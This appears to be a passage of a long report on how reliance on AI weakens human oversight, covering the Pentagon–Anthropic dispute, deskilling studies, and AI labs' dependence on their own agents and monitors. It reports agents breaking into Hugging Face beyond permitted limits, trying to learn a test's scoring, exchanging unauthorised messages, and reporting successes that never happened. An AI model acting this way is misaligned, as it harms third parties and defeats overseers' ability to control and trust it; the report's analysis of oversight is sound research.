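The government still wanted Anthropic's best products. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a new model that is very good at finding weaknesses in software, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using it. Michael told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment". The Pentagon could replace Claude for most of its work, but Anthropic regained some leverage once it had a model that others could not match.

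### Bargaining power on each side

The Pentagon left Anthropic even though Claude was already inside classified systems and Hegseth himself described its capabilities as "exquisite". The military's dependence therefore did not give the company enough power to keep two contract terms, let alone gain new advantages. This is good evidence against the simple claim that suppliers control the governments that rely on them. But unlike a county benefits office, the Pentagon has an enormous budget and several alternatives.

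The government also had powers that ordinary customers lack. Anthropic's contract was worth at most $100 million a year on average, but the company estimated that the full ban would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Most of the threat came from the ban's effect on its business with other companies. In June, the Commerce Department reportedly put export controls on two of Anthropic's newest models, then lifted them 18 days later. This was another example of the power a government has over an AI company, although Harris and Cho do not establish that it was connected to the dispute.

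Private demand protected Anthropic from much of this. Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the government's actions, so people who disapproved had some influence as customers even though nobody had consulted them as voters. On 19 November, Anthropic listed its shares and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. That was about 400 times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract. The listing shows that a leading AI company need not depend on public contracts for its wealth, which weakens the link in the loop from government dependence back to company resources. It does not show that Anthropic could have survived the full ban, because Lin had blocked most of it.

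Competition helped the Pentagon escape lock-in and also made it expensive for any supplier to refuse its demands. Hegseth could reject Anthropic's limits because other companies were ready to supply the Pentagon. A safeguard that only one company adopts will last only while its customers don't mind it or can't easily switch suppliers. More competition in AI, which some people want as a protection against powerful companies, would probably also weaken such safeguards.

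Politics may have influenced who won the contracts. In the reported memo, Amodei told his staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump. If true, this would be direct evidence for the second link of the loop, in which political influence brings public contracts. But Amodei had just lost the contract, which may have biased his account. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which does not show that it rewarded anyone else for donations or loyalty.

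This case comes closest to the one of the three outcomes possible for the benefits agency in which officials hold the power. A supplier's refusal could partly make up for the loss of human refusal described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, but the Pentagon has made refusing riskier. The AI industry lost little, since at least eight companies took on classified work. The military removed one supplier but is no less reliant on AI.

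Congress could write limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law. The government's main objection to Anthropic's terms would then not apply, because elected legislators would have set the limits. Every supplier would have to follow the same rules, so none would lose the military's business to a less careful rival.

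## Experiments on whether people who rely on AI can still check it

A rule that keeps a human in charge of a weapon or a disability claim helps only if that human can tell when the AI system is wrong. People may miss its errors because they accept a machine's output too readily (automation bias) or because they have lost the skill to spot them through lack of practice (deskilling).

Both let errors through, so they are easy to confuse. Suppose an AI agent at the invented benefits agency drafts a wrongful refusal and the approver signs it. She may have:

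- checked less, by skimming the draft without opening the medical file, where she would have seen the mistake;
- checked worse, by reading the whole file but interpreting it to fit the conclusion she had already seen;
- lost the skill to check, so that she could not have decided the claim correctly even with a blank form and a free afternoon.

Checking less and checking worse are forms of automation bias, while losing the skill to check is deskilling. These problems need different remedies. An approver who skims needs more time or a better reason to read closely. If the AI's draft sways her, the agency could hide it until she has written down her own view. If she has lost the skill, neither remedy will help, and she needs retraining.

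### Why supervising agents might make people worse at it

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called the irony of automation. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is for the machine's rare failures.

They think AI agents make this worse. A chatbot produces one answer to check, but an agent makes plans, chooses tools and edits files faster than anyone can read, and it may report a success that never happened. The user usually has to check all this while also wanting the task finished. After dozens of requests for permission, she stops reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. She also loses track of the work because she is no longer doing it.

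Training could then reinforce the problem. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the system did well. If tired people approve plans that sound confident and are easy to skim, training may produce more such plans, which people will check even less. This feedback loop could occur without any lobbying or supplier lock-in. Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop and do not measure it.

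Mitchell and colleagues' argument is much better supported in some parts than in others. Experiments show that people accept wrong suggestions from machines and are drawn towards an answer they see before forming their own. Decades of research on older automation support the claim that people who passively monitor a system lose track of what it is doing. The evidence about agents is more limited. One study found that experienced developers took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on self-reports, including a personal blog and an anonymous Reddit post. They cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but brain connectivity doesn't measure whether someone can catch an error.

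Mitchell and colleagues' central claim, that long use of agents makes people worse at supervising them, is therefore mostly an inference. One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. That is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder, but it doesn't show that people will fail to adapt.

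### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the colon for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of doctors' performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. The centres used the software on some days and not others, so the researchers could see how doctors performed without it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had almost 28 years of experience on average. In the three months before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations,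 or 28.4%. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of 648 examinations without AI, or 22.4%. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Three months is a very short time for doctors to lose a skill they had practised for decades, so they may instead have searched less carefully. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the Polish study, Zhou (2025) mentions an eye-tracking study in which people's gaze travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. A doctor who gets used to waiting for the software's mark might keep doing so on days when no mark will appear. Zhou points out that the Polish researchers did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the colon. That figure would have helped show whether the doctors were checking less or had become worse at recognising adenomas.

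AI may also not have caused the fall. The researchers compared autumn patients with winter patients, without assigning them at random. The later group was slightly younger and included more men. The link with AI persisted after the researchers adjusted for such differences, but Zhou thinks some distortion probably remains. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only this study.

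A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies between them. The trial measured how often they found a polyp, a growth in the colon, that was at least 5 millimetres across:

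| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any deskilling may wear off, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegians had stopped. Alternatively, the software may never have changed how the experienced Norwegians worked, as they found no more polyps with it than without it.

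The trial makes a large, lasting loss among experienced doctors unlikely. Their odds of finding a polyp were 7% lower after the period with AI than before it, with a plausible range from 24% lower to 12% higher. The odds fell by 31% in the Polish study, but the comparison is rough because the two studies counted different growths. The evidence on less experienced doctors is weaker, because three of the seven did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase, and all seven gained about a year and a half of experience during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

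Learning with AI may even help beginners. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study covered only six doctors and used existing records.

The Polish and Norwegian studies tested whether doctors could work without AI. Overseeing AI requires a slightly different skill, such as noticing a growth that the software missed. Doctors who get worse at detection without AI will probably also miss more of the software's errors, but neither study measured this.

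### Students and programmers tested without AI

Experiments on learning show more clearly that AI can help or harm, depending on whether the learner or the AI does the work. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a randomised trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with access to a basic tutor built on GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 48% higher on practice problems than students without AI. On a later exam without the tutor, they scored 17% lower than the students who had practised without AI. Neither the students nor their teachers could easily have noticed the problem during practice, because the practice scores were so high.

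The same review describes a trial in which 968 people practised responding to others with empathy, while an AI system only assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, roughly the difference between an average performer and one who beats five out of six others. People probably learn when they do the work themselves, but not when AI does it for them. However, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cautions that these trials varied the software people used and did not directly observe how much thinking they did for themselves.

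The design of the tutor matters too. *AI Cosmos* (2026) randomly assigned 54 people to one of three AI systems for learning programming, then gave them a problem to solve alone. Two of the systems could not give complete solutions, and the one of these that also had extra teaching features produced the largest gains. Everyone used AI, so the experiment cannot show whether the best system was better than learning without it.

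Most of these experiments are also short. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) lists trials that compared AI with no AI and then tested people unaided. One gave 452 programming students in Munich a single 90-minute exercise, and the researchers could analyse only 275 of them. Another followed 77 medical interns for two weeks. Such trials can't show what happens to an approver who has worked with agents for five years.

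*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) covers a longer period but isn't an experiment. It followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. A style of practice that suggested reliance on AI was associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users linked to teams for two elite competitions. Strong programmers may use AI in ways that help them learn, or programmers who were already struggling may have turned to AI more often. Nobody supervises Codeforces contests, so some of the recorded skill may also be the AI's rather than the user's.

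These studies are mostly about people who never acquired a skill, not experts who lost one, so they apply more to the benefits agency's newest approvers, who have never decided a claim from scratch, than to its veterans. The newcomers may be the greater danger to oversight, since an expert who is out of practice at least knows what a good decision looks like.

### What people let Claude decide

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of dependence in real conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

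They call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A conversation rarely reveals what someone truly values, so they mainly counted conversations that could lead to one of these outcomes. In such a conversation, Claude might confirm a delusion about a government plot. A user might say that she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance, or let it write every message to her partner and make most of her other decisions.

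The sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. One Claude model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the potential for disempowerment in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The most common severe problem, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two severe problems were rarer. But at that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 daily conversations with the most common problem.

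In 0.048% of conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a false belief. In 0.018%, the user showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as regretting a message Claude had drafted. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret something may never tell Claude. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

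The counts depend on how accurate the model's ratings are. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. When a problem occurs once in 1,300 conversations, even a small rate of false alarms could greatly inflate the count. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

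They also examined over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average when a conversation had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Users who had acted against their values gave a thumbs up less often than average, often because they regretted what they had done. Users who had adopted a false belief still gave a thumbs up more often than average, probably because they did not know the belief was false. User satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect the errors that people most need help noticing.

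The share of these rated conversations with signs of potential disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues can't say why. People may have begun to trust Claude more, or different people may have begun to leave ratings.

One of their experiments is relevant to the training loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear. Developers train AI systems partly with a preference model, software that predicts which answer people would prefer. On 360 invented prompts, a standard preference model neither strongly favoured disempowering answers nor discouraged them. This is mild evidence against the idea that training on people's approval steadily makes the problem worse, but the prompts were about personal questions and advice, not an agent's requests for permission.

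The study shows that some people let Claude decide things for them, which is different from losing the ability to decide. Sharma and colleagues say that deskilling is not always disempowering, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still get where she wants to go with GPS. The lost skill matters more for oversight than this example suggests, because she also can't tell when the GPS is wrong.

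### From individuals to institutions

None of these studies shows an institution losing its ability to correct an AI system. Institutions can compensate for weaker staff by adding a second reader or auditing a sample of decisions. A hospital may do better overall even if its doctors get worse at working without AI. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without it. If similar software lowers doctors' unaided detection rate by six percentage points, patients still benefit on the days when the software works.

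Oversight can also fail when people keep their skills. The benefits agency became unable to re-decide claims mainly because it did not replace the caseworkers who retired, which would have been true even if every remaining approver had kept her skill. In the Robodebt scandal, a skilled official found the error and her managers ignored her.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that individual effects could spread through competition. People who work with AI may outcompete those who don't, even if their work no longer reflects their values, and important work would then drift away from what anyone wants. They cannot test this hypothesis with their data.

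To connect the two levels, researchers would have to measure both in the same places. Suppose 40 benefits offices agreed to adopt the same AI agents, and a lottery decided which offices started first. Every three months, researchers could plant errors in some of the agents' drafts and ask staff to decide some claims without AI. Once a year, the researchers could introduce a systematic error, such as a rule that wrongly refuses people with one rare illness, and intercept the refusals before they reached claimants. They would then measure how long each office took to notice the pattern, find its cause and correct every affected claim.

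If offices whose staff did worse on the individual tests also took longer to correct the systematic error, the decline in individual skill would be weakening the institution. If they corrected it just as quickly, audits and second readers would probably be making up for the decline. The study would have to run for several years, partly because staff turnover may matter as much as fading skill.

### Practice, rotation and planted errors

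Mitchell and colleagues propose changes for the developers of agents and the organisations that use them. An agent could ask the user for her own view before showing its recommendation or, before a risky step, ask what evidence would change her mind. It could also group related actions for one careful review instead of interrupting her dozens of times. Employers could enforce breaks, stop rewarding people for the volume of work they approve, and make sure that reviewers don't benefit from approving it. The proposals are based on earlier research into automation and attention, but the paper does not test them on people who supervise agents.

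Some systems designed to reduce overreliance may be hard to sell. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike such systems, which fits the high ratings that Sharma and colleagues found. Employers and governments are therefore more likely than consumers to insist on them.

Regular work without AI is the most direct protection against deskilling, but it may not be enough. In the Polish study, 47% of the colonoscopies the researchers counted after the software arrived were still done without it, and detection in those examinations fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, alternating between assisted and unassisted days did not prevent it. The Norwegian doctors, who stopped using AI altogether, showed no clear loss. Longer periods without AI might therefore work better than alternating days, though the two studies differ in too many ways to settle this.

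Practising a task well also takes feedback, which unaided work doesn't always provide. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out that day. An approver who decides a claim without a draft could compare her decision with a colleague's and learn from the difference. How well such training works also matters in the long run, because whether people can relearn determines whether a decline in the capacity equation is permanent.

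Rotation can mean moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task, or between different tasks. Moving between tasks may reduce fatigue and so help people who have started to check less. But an approver who moves from disability drafts to housing drafts gets no practice in deciding either kind of claim.

Planted errors mainly measure how well people check the AI's work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that employers could misuse the results for surveillance, and that any measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it. Approvers might learn what the planted errors look like and search only for those.

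The test also needs enough planted errors to distinguish a real decline from chance. Suppose the benefits agency plants 100 errors in January and 100 in December, and its approvers catch 40 and then 30. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. With 400 errors in each month, chance would be very unlikely to produce the same fall from 40% to 30%. The agency's 90 approvers handle about 360,000 drafts a month, so it would need to plant an error in about one of every 900 drafts.

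When an approver misses an error in a draft, the agency cannot tell from the miss alone why it happened. To find out, the agency could give her a similar claim with no draft and plenty of time. If she decides it correctly, she still has the skill, and the agency should change how she reviews drafts. If she keeps getting such claims wrong, giving her more time with each draft will not make her an effective check.

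## AI laboratories that depend on their own agents

Anthropic and OpenAI build AI agents and rely on them for much of their own work. Their staff know the technology better than almost any customer does, and can change an agent that misbehaves. If these companies struggle to check what their agents do, an ordinary government office will probably have more trouble.

### What the companies count

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into the shared code it runs in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Anthropic's leaders have publicly given a higher estimate of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experiments. Neither figure shows who decided what the code should do.

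Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, introduces an index of how much AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks AI, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, where the AI does at least large parts of a task under close direction.

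Anthropic took these measurements itself, partly by using a Claude-based agent to sort about 15,000 tasks into the levels, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i dati*. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky. The growth is too large for a modest bias in the ratings to explain, but the exact figure of 26% is less reliable.

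OpenAI also relied on its own assessment when it announced in September that it had an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no minimum success rate, so a system that completed one in three such tasks might qualify. OpenAI's next goal, for March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions.

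By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, the agents had run for less total time than the staff worked. An agent may achieve much more or much less in eight hours than a person does in a day, so the ratio measures use rather than output.

Some of the dependence shows in small changes to daily work. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026 as people asked agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions. At Anthropic, one employee had not written code for about five months. Another said of days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are anecdotes, and Anthropic chose which of its employees' accounts to publish. But a company that had to work without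 agents for a month would need people who could still write the code and answer the questions that agents now handle.

### More code than people can read

A company can produce more code by running more agents, which takes computing power. Checking that code properly requires hours of work from people who understand it, and they take years to train.

Suppose an AI laboratory merges 150 changes a day and has 100 hours of skilled reviewing time. It doubles its computing power every year, and its agents' output doubles too. Hiring increases reviewing time by 20% a year.

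| | Changes per day | Reviewing hours per day | Minutes per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 150 | 100 | 40 |
| After one year | 300 | 120 | 24 |
| After two years | 600 | 144 | 14 |
| After three years | 1,200 | 173 | 9 |

If a careful review takes 30 minutes, the reviewers have time to spare at first. Three years later, they can carefully review only 346 of the 1,200 changes, even though there are more reviewers and none has lost any skill.

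The laboratory could have an AI system review everything and pass the riskiest quarter to people. They would need 150 hours to review those 300 changes, leaving 23 hours to spot-check about 45 of the 900 changes that no person would otherwise read. This could work well, perhaps better than having tired people skim everything. But it depends on the AI reviewer's ability to recognise risky changes, and the spot checks are the laboratory's only direct way to find out whether it can.

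Anthropic also reports that human review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed code changes before they merge. When Anthropic tested this tool on old code, it found that the tool would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. That is a real improvement, because the company's existing checks had missed all of those bugs, but about two-thirds would still have got through. When Claude reviews code that Claude wrote, the author and the reviewer may also have the same blind spots, which is less likely with two people trained in different places.

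### A company that doubled its output

The best measurements of this problem come from a mid-sized business software company, not an AI laboratory. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it merges. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

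| | Before the goal | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The company reached its goal after ten months. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using the tools, and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI made developers about 1.5 times as productive by this measure. The size of the effect is uncertain because the developers chose when to start. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that the extra pull requests were not just old work cut into smaller pieces.

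The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share with no human reviewer rose from about 11% before the goal to about 32% by April 2026. People were therefore reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before, while the number that nobody reviewed had grown ninefold. Much of the remaining human review was also lighter. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without a comment as before.

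He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in code quality. The share of pull requests that the company merged stayed fairly steady, falling from 91% to 85%. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

These results are good evidence against the claim that less human review quickly leads to disaster. They are weaker evidence that oversight still works, since a revert happens only after somebody notices a fault. He and colleagues point out that their measures miss many defects and do not capture how hard the code will be to maintain. For example, a company might discover in 2028 that nobody understands a part of its software that AI wrote and reviewed in 2026.

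The study also suggests that review declined because there was too much code to review. Among changes from the same author in the same month, AI-written ones were about as likely as others to get a human reviewer. Reviewers therefore don't seem to have shown automation bias by letting code through because AI wrote it.

Evidence from public software projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. About 80% of changes with no trace of AI were reviewed by someone other than the contributor who submitted them, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Review fell below 30% for contributors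 whose work shows the strongest signs of automation, whom the paper calls fleet operators. But the rate for that group was only about 50% in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, so some of the difference comes from the contributors themselves and not from their use of agents.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI were closed without explicit review. Changes from people with little responsibility for the code got less scrutiny than those from core members. Even when a review takes place, a person may have little part in it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites research in which AI agents did a substantial part of the review of AI-written changes, while people often steered the agent instead of examining the code themselves. It also cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated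 code than human-written code. Research by He and colleagues found no extra rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. Checking an AI's code may therefore take more human time per change while the number of changes is rising.

None of this research covers the private code that OpenAI and Anthropic use to build their most advanced models. A missed error could do more harm there, because a fault in the code that trains or tests a model might affect the next model, which will then write more code.

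### Monitoring 30,000 agents

Code review checks what agents produce, but an agent can also do harm while it works. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. Software screens every action before an agent carries it out, and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That is at least 21,000 blocked decisions. A low rate could mean that the agents rarely attempt anything they shouldn't, or that the software misses much of what it should block.

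A slower system scans the records afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated checks, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. BusinessToday reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that it scans 50 to 100 million a week. People therefore see roughly one in every one or two million transcripts through this route.

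That ratio is less alarming than it sounds, because no company could employ enough people to read 50 million transcripts a week, and most of them are presumably dull. The 50 that reach people should include the worst ones. Anthropic could test this by planting transcripts of serious misbehaviour and counting how many reach a human reviewer, much as the benefits agency could plant errors in its drafts. The published numbers measure only the amount of monitoring, and a figure from such a test would help show how effective it is.

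Companies can also use computing power for checking. In one sample week in July, Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work. The share was about 12% for research that AI itself carried out. Anthropic considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and went far beyond what OpenAI had permitted. The long delay before anyone found out is the most telling part for oversight.

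The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended and four days after the disclosure.

The same day, OpenAI shut down the service in which it trained its agents, and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused some training, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. OpenAI could therefore stop its agents once it knew what they had done, but its oversight was weak at noticing their actions in the first place.

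METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents took part in the test, that they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files without permission, and that about 700 joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal its answers. Outsiders could therefore reconstruct much of what happened, but only six weeks later and with records that OpenAI had kept.

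The finding about motive is less certain than the counts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that an agent's written reasoning does not always reflect what drove its actions, so even a complete record may not show why it acted.

The incident shows that a leading laboratory can fail to notice serious misconduct by hundreds of its agents, but not that dependence on agents caused the failure. These agents were taking a test, not doing work that OpenAI relied on, and weak monitoring could have caused the same delay at a company that wrote all its code by hand.

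Outsiders also depend on the companies to learn about such cases. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models and promised to publish more regularly. Outsiders cannot tell from these reports how often such behaviour occurs, because OpenAI decides what to look for and what to publish.

### Where people still intervene

By the companies' own figures, people remain involved in all of this work. Anthropic found no area of its research and development at AL5, the level at which AI would work without any human. At OpenAI, from roughly February to July, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what its researchers' agents wrote. OpenAI says people still choose research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause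 or release a model.

Experienced researchers still have better judgement than AI models in some situations. Anthropic took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked its models what to do next. Its best model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time, as judged by another Claude model. But in a repeat of the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. A person who can tell these two kinds of situation apart is still very useful.

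Anthropic's staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less over the past year. In May 2026, Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks, up from about 26% six months earlier. Anthropic counts a session as successful if Claude clearly completed the task without needing corrections, so the success rate could also rise because supervisors stopped looking for mistakes. Most of the improvement is probably real, since Claude also improved on tests with fixed answers. But a company worried about oversight needs to know whether its agent is getting better or its staff are paying less attention, and it can't tell from the success rate.

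OpenAI's restrictions on Astra, its newest model at the time, offer a small test of how much the laboratory depends on its agents. In the week after OpenAI tightened them in August, computing power used by models of that class fell by 59%, but work on other models made up about 85% of the difference. The laboratory could manage without free use of its best model, though it has not shown that it could do without agents altogether.

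### Has research become twice as fast?

In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent thought they produced about four times as much with Claude as they would have without AI. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* cites earlier METR research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Engineers' merged lines of code per day rose to eight times the 2024 level, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

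Even a true eightfold gain in coding could leave research less than twice as fast. Suppose a project takes ten months, five of them spent writing code and five spent choosing ideas, waiting for experiments and interpreting results. If agents make the coding eight times faster, it takes about 19 days instead of five months. The project then takes 5.6 months, so it is 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take five months. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic uses it to explain why human review has become a bottleneck.

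OpenAI similarly warns that overall progress will probably not keep pace with its figures on code and experiments. These figures therefore do not establish a sustained doubling of research speed due to AI, although one is possible.

An outside assessment has not settled the matter either. METR had unusually broad access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the information could help other AI developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it.

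In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This is better oversight than self-assessment, because an outsider with access to private data publicly disagreed with the company. But the review came out on 5 November, almost four months after 15 July, and some of the evidence behind it is secret.

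### From faster research to more money

A laboratory's reliance on its own agents could feed back into company power even if no public office becomes dependent on a supplier. If agents help the laboratory release better products sooner, it may earn more or raise more from investors. It can then buy more computing power and run more agents, which produce still more work for people to check. It may also spend some of the extra money on politics. Anthropic and OpenAI already spend money on lobbyists.

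Each step is plausible, but nobody has measured how much of a laboratory's revenue comes from its own use of agents. Other factors are changing at the same time. OpenAI's researchers each ran more experiments as they used agents more, but OpenAI notes that its computing power also grew significantly. A product may sell better because agents improved it, because the company trained a larger model, or because more customers wanted AI that year.

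The agents are expensive too. At the company He and colleagues studied, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, and the tool's cost per pull request rose more than tenfold. OpenAI's median researcher, ranked by agent use, used over $600 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Merging more code pays for itself only if it leads to something people will buy, and He and colleagues could not measure the value of the added code.

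A laboratory could learn more about how much it depends on its agents by choosing half its projects at random to go without them for three months, then comparing how soon each team finished and how well its product sold. Competing companies are unlikely to agree to this.

Competition might also prevent laboratories from profiting from these gains. If every leading laboratory speeds up by the same amount, none gains an advantage, and much of the benefit may go to customers through lower prices. Each laboratory would still have to keep its agents to avoid falling behind, and would have more of their work to check. Reliance on agents could then weaken human oversight without making any laboratory richer.

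## Opposition, investigations and laws that push back

In 2026, voters, regulators, state legislators and even AI companies' staff objected to how fast AI was advancing. Jedlička argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that theories of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of reaction.

In an August 2026 paper, Petr Jedlička of the Institute of Philosophy of the Czech Academy of Sciences examines Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating disruptions and the paper by Kulveit and colleagues. In both, he says, feedback always makes the risks worse, and society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks this is because both extend current trends and assume that people's attitudes won't change.

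### How society could change course

Jedlička observes that people act on what they believe about a technology, whether or not they are right. A healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to and withdraw their money. A forecast that AI will leave people powerless could instead prevent that outcome by provoking resistance. When a company dismisses staff, whom the public blames matters more than whether AI was the real reason.

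Such beliefs can turn into organised conflict. Jedlička imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose jobs or investments depend on the industry, opposed by people who have lost work or independence because of it. Many of those harmed would be skilled professionals, who may organise more easily than the English textile workers who smashed machines in 1811. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI.

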